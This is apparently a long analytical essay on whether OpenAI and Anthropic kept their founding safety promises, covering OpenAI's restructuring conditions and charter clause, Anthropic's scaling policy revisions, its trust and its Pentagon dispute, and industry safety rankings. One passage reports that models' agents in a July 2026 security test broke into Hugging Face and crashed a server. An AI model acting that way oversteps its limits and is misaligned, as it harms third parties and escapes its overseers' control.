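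The directors tried to remove a popular chief executive without giving staff a convincing reason, and they failed. They might have had more success blocking a model that employees also thought dangerous. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) sees little chance of another dramatic dismissal, because the current directors are pressing the company harder to deliver returns.

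### What the attorneys general preserved

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business in exchange for shares and become a separate charity. The company argued that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". SoftBank, a Japanese investor, disclosed in 2025 that it could cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

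OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it operates, not to object to its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits this decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also acknowledged that they and civic leaders had played a part. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups, says it helped get California to investigate.

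The restructuring went ahead in October 2025 on conditions set out in California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel statement from Delaware:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
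- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes about the agreement.

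These conditions are stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, under which directors weigh the mission against profit and only shareholders can sue. But Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. The attorneys general mainly made it harder for OpenAI to take that authority away.

The foundation can still give up its power over the company's board, because the agreement lets it surrender the special class of shares that carries that power. Not For Private Gain notes that others besides the foundation can dismiss directors. OpenAI has never published its definition of a "safety and security" matter, so outsiders can't tell when the rule against considering profit applies.

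Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they are supposed to supervise themselves. Under the agreement, they must in effect ignore shareholders' interests in some decisions and balance those interests against the mission in others, even in the same meeting.

### The first year under the conditions

Kolter's committee has used its power over releases. He testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence than the existence of the power, but Kolter did not give details such as which models the committee delayed, for how long and over what risk. Those details affect how much his testimony shows, because a company can easily accept a delay of a few days.

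The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was less reassuring. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to a security test on 27 June but advised that the test did not need to stop. The models' agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed such tests three days later. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told Kolter's committee about the early signs. Its members work part-time, and there is no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

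Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not expect the foundation to oversee the company much. He testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". But he was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to deny its supervisory role.

In September, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 conditions and rated OpenAI compliant with five and presumably compliant with eight. It listed three as potentially broken: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the foundation enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It rated the duty to reduce risks to teenagers and others as partly met, and could not tell whether OpenAI had set up the required board committees. It left open the last two conditions, whose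 deadlines had not yet passed. This is a mild verdict from a campaign that opposed the restructuring, though OpenAI could satisfy several of the conditions just by leaving its documents unchanged.

One of the two open conditions required the foundation to have a second director who was not on the company's board. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards. He also sits on the safety committee. In his government job, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

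Christiano is an unusual choice for a company that wants a compliant board. He has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Jordan News, *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, 2026). His appointment could hurt OpenAI if he persuades the committee to delay a valuable model. But OpenAI had to appoint somebody, and choosing a respected critic was also good for its reputation when it was under heavy criticism over the break-in.

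The *OpenAI Report Card*, which a campaign critical of OpenAI published a year into the agreement, gives the company little credit for the appointment. The campaign concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It points to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the agreement, when Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. It also accuses OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams in about two years.

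OpenAI disputes part of this, saying that the last of the four, the preparedness team, still exists. The foundation also argues that its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". In a letter to California's attorney general in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to do so. The campaign's strongest point is about conflicts of interest, because the agreement lets the company's board decide which of its own directors are independent.

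By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports. In November, California sued the company and the foundation under state unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable".

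### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI's most unusual promise, in the long-term safety section of its charter, covers the case in which another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously is about to reach AGI first. OpenAI would then "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The company wrote that it was concerned about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

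In the terms of the race model, OpenAI was promising to have no enmity towards a careful rival. This would help most when two labs were almost level, because the leader could take its time if it knew that the other lab would drop out. But the leader would have to trust the promise, and the wording leaves a lot unsettled:

| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" | Whose values count, and how careful is careful enough |
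| "comes close to building AGI before we do" | Whether the promise applies when OpenAI is just as close |
| "stop competing with and start assisting" | Whether OpenAI would have to stop training models, stop selling them or just stop trying to be first |
| "case-by-case agreements" | What happens if the other project doesn't want OpenAI's help |
| "a typical triggering condition might be" | Whether the suggested trigger is binding at all |

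The charter's suggested trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would have to estimate this from outside, since labs keep their most advanced work secret. Two projects could also meet this condition at the same time, and the charter has no rule for choosing between them. If the leading project is careless, the clause doesn't apply and OpenAI can keep competing.

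OpenAI didn't say in the charter who would decide whether to carry out the promise. Today the decision would probably fall to the company's directors, whom the foundation appoints. They would have to ignore shareholders' interests if the decision counted as a safety matter, but weigh them if it counted as a business matter, in which case large shareholders could sue them for ending a profitable business. So whether the promise is practical may depend on how OpenAI defines a safety matter, and it has not published that definition.

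There is no public record of OpenAI formally considering the clause. It came closest the weekend after Altman's dismissal in 2023, when the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever described the talks in a 2025 deposition and said he had opposed the idea. The merger would have joined OpenAI to a safety-minded competitor, but the directors were trying to resolve a leadership crisis, and Anthropic was not known to be close to AGI.

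Anthropic is now a more plausible candidate, given how strong its models are. But in November 2026, shortly before it went public, Altman said he didn't know whether its approach was safe (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). His doubt may be justified, but Anthropic is also his competitor. Its founders left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders, and the clause works only if those leaders trust the project they are supposed to help.

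On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of five principles that omits the clause, but the charter is still on OpenAI's website with the clause in full. Not For Private Gain confirmed in September that it was there. Euronews (2026) therefore went too far in reporting that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

In the closest passage of the new principles, Altman (2026, *Our principles*) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the earlier commitment because it could mean a pause even if no competitor is ahead. But it is weaker in that OpenAI would not have to help anyone else finish first, and would presumably start competing again afterwards.

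Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he didn't mention the clause in the same document. That omission broke the promise only if the clause no longer applies. In a policy agenda published that June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles, which suggests that they have replaced the charter in practice.

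There is a principled case for dropping the clause, which assumes that one project will reach AGI first and that the others should help it. Altman wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the answer is to share the technology widely so that no one has the ring. Anyone who believes this should hesitate to help a single lab win, however careful that lab is. The founders' original objection to Google was similar. But OpenAI could have made this argument openly and amended the charter.

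The restructuring agreements may be why OpenAI hasn't deleted the clause. California requires the company to publish the charter, and Delaware requires it to use the charter's principles to carry out the mission. Neither state explicitly bars changes to the text, and the charter is not on California's list of documents that the company needs the foundation's approval to change. But deleting the clause would obviously provoke two officials who can go to court, while leaving it up has almost no downside for OpenAI as long as nobody invokes it.

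### Did the mission need the money?

Musk's lawsuit put much of this history before a jury in the spring of 2026. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose he had paid for. In May the jury decided that he had brought his claims too late. It did not decide whether the founders had promised to remain a nonprofit, whether they had broken such a promise, or whether the restructuring was fair to the charity, so the verdict does not show that OpenAI acted properly. The attorneys general can still raise those questions because, unlike Musk, they act for the public.

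OpenAI's defence is that the mission required capital. Its 2018 charter gives this some support, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected to need "substantial resources" and had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. Donors had provided only a small part of the $1 billion that the founders announced in 2015, and training a leading model soon cost far more than donors were likely to give. Musk himself had backed a for-profit company in 2017, when he expected to control it. Without investors, OpenAI would probably have become a minor research institute.

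The restructuring also gave the foundation assets it could spend. Not For Private Gain counts this as a benefit, though it regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, and it puts the foundation's stake at nearly $200 billion by September 2026. In March the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is about half a percent of the stake, whereas a private foundation would have to spend 5 percent, or about $10 billion.

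In exchange, the foundation gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI built AGI, the outcome its founders cared about most. Suppose OpenAI builds AGI and becomes worth $10 trillion, and the old caps would have limited investors and staff to $1 trillion. The nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, but a 26 percent stake would bring it $2.6 trillion. These figures are invented, and a capped OpenAI might never have raised enough money to get there. But the more successful OpenAI becomes, the more the change favours investors over the public.

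The defence also assumes that OpenAI must be at the frontier. The founders believed this in 2015, when Google seemed to have no serious competitor. It is harder to believe now, because several labs are near the frontier, including one started by safety-minded former OpenAI staff. Under the charter, OpenAI could fulfil its mission by helping one of them. Its leaders have instead treated falling behind as a failure of the mission. On that view, the mission requires meeting every investor demand.

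Some of those demands turned out to be negotiable. In December 2024 OpenAI argued that investors needed a simpler structure, and offered to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit keep control, and SoftBank still completed its investment by the end of 2025, CNBC reported. OpenAI had been ready to give up nonprofit control, its oldest safeguard, for money it was able to raise without doing so. Investors may have needed the profit cap removed, since nobody tested whether they would have paid with the cap in place.

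## Did Anthropic's founding commitments constrain it?

Several people who spoke to Dario Amodei in Anthropic's first two years came away believing that the company would build models near the frontier of AI capability, because safety research needed them, but would not push the frontier forward. This is the earliest promise that people attribute to Anthropic, and the company never published it.

### The disputed promise about the frontier

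*Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, got the impression from Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen similarly understood from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would train leading models for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to move first.

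Amodei's public remarks also suggested restraint, though he didn't promise it. In a 2022 podcast he said Anthropic shouldn't be racing ahead or building models far bigger than other companies'. In March 2023 Anthropic said it had kept the first Claude for safety research and was releasing it now that the best public models had nearly caught up. But in a pitch deck for investors that leaked that spring, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

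In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it set "new industry benchmarks". One critic, commenting on the LessWrong post *Anthropic AI made the right call*, contrasted this announcement with what Moskovitz had understood and accused Anthropic's staff of lying about the company's plans.

Defenders replied that on most tests Claude 3 was only about as good as GPT-4, which was a year old. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he never had the impression, even before he joined, that the company would avoid advancing the state of the art. Other employees reportedly described holding back as a priority for a time, but never a policy. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a piece critical of Anthropic, concedes that holding back was not a hard public commitment.

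Without a written commitment, nobody can check whether Anthropic broke its word. Moskovitz and Branwen remember the same thing, so Amodei probably said something that encouraged their belief, which helped Anthropic with people who feared a race. He may have misled them, or changed his mind after ChatGPT, or they may have heard what they hoped to hear. Whatever restraint Anthropic had in 2022 did not last, since by April 2026 it had built Mythos, whose hacking ability was well ahead of the trend.

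Hubinger's defence relied on a second promise. He wrote that Anthropic's strategy had been vague at first but now centred on its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the company would develop and release models only within that policy's limits.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed to protect a model with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if the model could do something dangerous, such as help people with modest skills make a biological weapon. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined.

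Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. That promise gave the commitment force. It made no exception for a competitor pulling ahead, and it was among the most specific and potentially most expensive promises that AI labs have made.

Anthropic kept the promise when it first revised the policy, in October 2024. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it repeated that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But it loosened the rules on testing. It replaced some fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, and it required a full round of tests every six months instead of every three.

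That autumn Anthropic also listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's requirements in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in some tests it hadn't used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These were small failings, and a company that didn't take the policy seriously probably wouldn't have looked for them. The weak tests matter more than the missed deadline, because the policy could require stronger safeguards only if Anthropic noticed what a model could do.

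Two revisions in 2025 are harder to defend. In March, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Its policy document now records the decision, but its website summary described the update as minor and mentioned only the looser commitment that replaced the old one. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published after Claude Opus 4's release that May, warned that the ASL-4 definition was missing.

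On 14 May Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect a model from theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that people who wanted a biological weapon were more likely to trick the public model into helping them than to steal a copy. This is plausible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 and so had to meet the standard.

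The policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous material in users' requests and the model's answers. When it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes the cost to the company as reasonable. Up to then, the policy had made Anthropic do more safety work but had never forced it to stop developing models.

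### Version 3.0 gives up the promise

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed another threshold, the ability to automate the work of entry-level AI researchers. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unconditional promise to pause.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are among its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

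It justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint achieves little unless the others join in, because the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. It argues that if Anthropic paused while others trained and released poorly protected models, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest of the industry. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

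Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the risk of a catrastrophe and everyone else's add 8. If Anthropic stopped and the risk from other companies stayed the same, the total would fall from 9 points to 8. To justify continuing, Anthropic therefore has to believe that its presence makes its rivals considerably safer, by at least 1 point in this example. It can point to the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted after its own, but its critics can point to ChatGPT, which OpenAI rushed to release after hearing about Claude.

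The argument also leaves out the difference between a pause and an exit. A company that stops training for six months still has its staff and its existing models to study. By Mowshowitz's reading of its stock-market filing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, which would pay for a lot of safety research. A long pause would be harder to sustain, because Anthropic has promised to spend several times that amount on computing power.

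Competition was only part of Anthropic's explanation. It also found the thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also done less about AI safety than it had hoped.

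Some of the safeguards may also have been impossible. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest security standard for protecting a model, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to pause until it met such a standard might have had to pause indefinitely.

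Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals press ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up its promise before any competitor had forced it to choose between that promise and its competitive position.

There is an honest reason to change the policy early. Anthropic writes that it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. If the company knew it would not pause when the time came, employees and governments were better off hearing so in February 2026 than during a crisis. A promise a company can't keep can also do harm by persuading officials that they don't need to regulate.

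Critics mostly object to what Anthropic led people to expect in the years before the change. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some had joined Anthropic or defended it in public because of the policy. They had good reason to think it was binding, because Anthropic's staff had presented it that way. In his October 2023 essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger recommended such policies to people who wanted AI development to stop.

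Both sides can be right, because dropping a promise openly is better than secretly planning to break it but still lets down the people who relied on it. But the original policy was valuable because it was supposed to hold when competitors did not cooperate, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that they might not.

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. It has met some of these goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. The goal was to match everything that outside hackers found through Anthropic's reward programme. This was demanding, but Anthropic chose the goal, and meeting it didn't require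 holding back a model. Another goal, met by April, was only to launch ambitious research projects on security.

### What Anthropic still promises about its rivals

Anthropic did not abandon pausing altogether. In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it sets out competitor-contingent commitments, which are safety promises whose content depends on what rival developers do. They cover three scenarios:

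| Scenario | What Anthropic must believe | What it must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
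| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic has no duty to delay in the most likely situation, where several labs are close together and one of them is careless. It would have no clear lead, and it couldn't say that all its competitors have strong safety measures. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing anyway, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. It always had that freedom, but the 2023 promise was meant to remove the choice not to pause.

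Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead closely follows the logic of the race model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Its commitment to match careful competitors is a reasonable strategy for a stag hunt, where each side is willing to be careful if the others are. This second commitment is more demanding than OpenAI's clause on careless rivals, which only permits weaker safeguards, but it no longer applies if even one company is careless.

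Both duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is a plausible cause. By doubling, Anthropic means fitting two years of progress into one. If AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, from three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, they would improve 81-fold in a year at double the speed.

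Anthropic has changed the definition twice since February. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect when AI starts improving itself at an accelerating rate. The change fits that purpose, but it means Anthropic could hand over much of its research to AI before either duty to delay took effect.

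When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still the latest listed. Shortly before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic disclosed that it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

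### Who could make Anthropic stop?

Anthropic's founders did not want to rely on their own good intentions, so in 2023 they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Their special class of stock pays nothing but lets them elect directors.

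By October 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it had left one of those seats empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive broke any tie. If the three trust-elected directors had voted against the two Amodeis and an investors' director, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote.

The share offering in November made the trust's majority less secure. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic told investors that directors in the trust's class would make up a majority of the board. But the trust elects only three of them by itself. According to Ortutay, it nominates a seventh director, who may hold the tie-breaking vote, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must approve that director's appointment or removal. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at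 Berkeley, told her that the trust cannot make managers' day-to-day decisions, and that if it disagrees with them it "may not be able to remove a majority".

Shareholders have always had a way to override the trust. The lawyers who helped design it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could do so, and that the required share would grow as the technology became more powerful. Fortune (2026) calls this a "kill switch". The public can't see exactly how it works because Anthropic has never published the trust agreement. Mowshowitz read the share offering documents and concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them.

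OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and staff could apparently defeat the trust by voting, which would make a confrontation less chaotic but no more likely to end in the trust's favour.

The trust's choices so far don't suggest it wants a confrontation. Its three directors in October were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief and White House official. All have run large organisations, but none is known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

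The trust does have some say over safety itself. Since April 2026 it can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Normally the chief executive and another Anthropic official decide whether a model is safe enough. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This gives the trust a veto in the situation that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. However, Anthropic's managers write the report and can avoid the veto by arguing that the risk is low in absolute terms. Anthropic can also change the policy without the trust's consent, as long as it consults the trust first.

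Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas said in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen anything in Anthropic's offering documents that explicitly required managers to leave the decision about a dangerous release to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees.

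The documents give ordinary shareholders even less power than they give the trust. The founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote comes from a single share with no economic value, and strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes. Gadinis points out that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would let its directors turn down a bid as generous as the one Elon Musk made for Twitter.

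If Anthropic puts profit ahead of safety, its founders can't blame a shareholder vote. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. These gifts are large, but their value rises with the share price, so they give nobody a reason to slow down. Anthropic remains exposed to pressure from customers, lenders, competitors, and employees whose pay depends on the stock.

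### The limits that held

Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. It supplied Claude to the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $200 million, on the condition that the military did not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Amodei until 27 February 2026 to agree. Amodei replied in a public statement that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

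President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, and Google signed one in April.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November,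 according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

This dispute is the best evidence that Anthropic's principles can constrain it. Anthropic had set specific limits beforehand, and it kept them while its two main rivals took the business. The contract was small, about 1 percent of the $16.8 billion that Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The designation was much more dangerous because it could drive away companies that work for the military, and Hegseth had threatened to impose it before Amodei refused.

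Anthropic benefited from its stand. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend, and the stand probably helped the company recruit. But Amodei could not have known beforehand whether the publicity would make up for a fight with the government, and it may not have done so.

The limits were also narrower than many admirers assumed. Anthropic was already doing classified work and wanted to continue. The surveillance limit protected only Americans. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI is too unreliable to control them, so he could accept them later if AI becomes reliable enough.

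Anthropic lost money and political favour by refusing the Pentagon, but it could keep training better models, which a pause would have prevented. Its conduct that week suggests that it will give up revenue for its principles more readily than its place at the frontier. This fits the idea that competition overrides founding motives, but it also fits the founders' original belief that a careful lab is of little use unless it is among the leaders. The refusal is harder to reconcile with the idea that motives never mattered, since Google and OpenAI had similar technology and the same customer but made the opposite choice.

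### Coxon's resignation

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

Hubinger, who by then led Anthropic's alignment science work, responded that his own estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was more than 10 percent, but he judged that current models pose little risk. These views are compatible because the danger he has in mind comes from models that nobody has built yet. They also explain how someone can take the risk seriously and keep working at Anthropic.

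But that position depends on Anthropic noticing when its models become dangerous and then stopping. In 2023 Hubinger could point to a written promise that it would. Now he has to rely on the company's judgement, unless its competitors are far behind or just as careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for the industry to slow down, Amodei (2026) writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

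Coxon's warning was public partly because Anthropic also promises in its policy not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Until 2024, Anthropic put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. It began removing them that year, after OpenAI was criticized for a similar practice.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with bold stands that had substantial costs and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers that culture inadequate. He thinks a lab can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". Coxon and Hubinger disagree less about the size of the danger than about whether being better than the alternatives is reason enough to stay.

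## Do labs founded over safety behave more safely than the others?

Hubinger's case for staying at Anthropic is stronger if the company is more careful than its competitors. Founders who said they feared AI, or the people who might control it, started four of the leading developers: DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Four others have no such founding story. Meta was already a large social media company, and Alibaba a large online retailer, when they began building AI models. Z.ai grew out of a university laboratory in Beijing in 2019, and the head of a Chinese hedge fund started DeepSeek in 2023.

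### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Leaks and press reports did not count.

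The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average for this was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which owns DeepMind, all finished in the top six. Any three given companies would all place there by chance about 4 percent of the time. But the other three were Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, whose founders had not said they feared AI. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, so being a large company at the frontier explains the result at least as well as a founding motive does.

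A low score can also mean that a company didn't disclose its work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Their study doesn't cover xAI or the Chinese developers, so it can't establish whether labs founded over safety behave more safely than the others.

### The AI Safety Index

The newest broad ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers all eight companies and the French developer Mistral. Six academics and a campaigner read evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

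| Company | Started | Founders feared AI or who would control it | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Yes | 2.66 | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Yes | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | No | 1.32 | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | No | 0.88 | D- | C- | Yes |
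| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | No | 0.87 | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | 2023 | Yes | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | No | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 2023 | Feared dependence on American AI | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Anthropic scored twice as high as Meta, and Meta scored twice as high as xAI. No company did better than a C+ overall. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, DeepMind got a D, and every other company failed. The founders of those three labs had warned about this danger, so it matters that only their labs passed. But reviewers called even the top-scoring companies' efforts "entirely inadequate".

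The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as voluntary safety rules eroding before governments have replaced them. Meta had no founding promise about safety, yet it retreated too, which fits the idea that competition makes labs more alike.

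### Could the ranking be luck?

Mistral's founders worried about foreign dominance, which puts it in neither group. Without Mistral, eight companies remain, and half of them are safety-founded.

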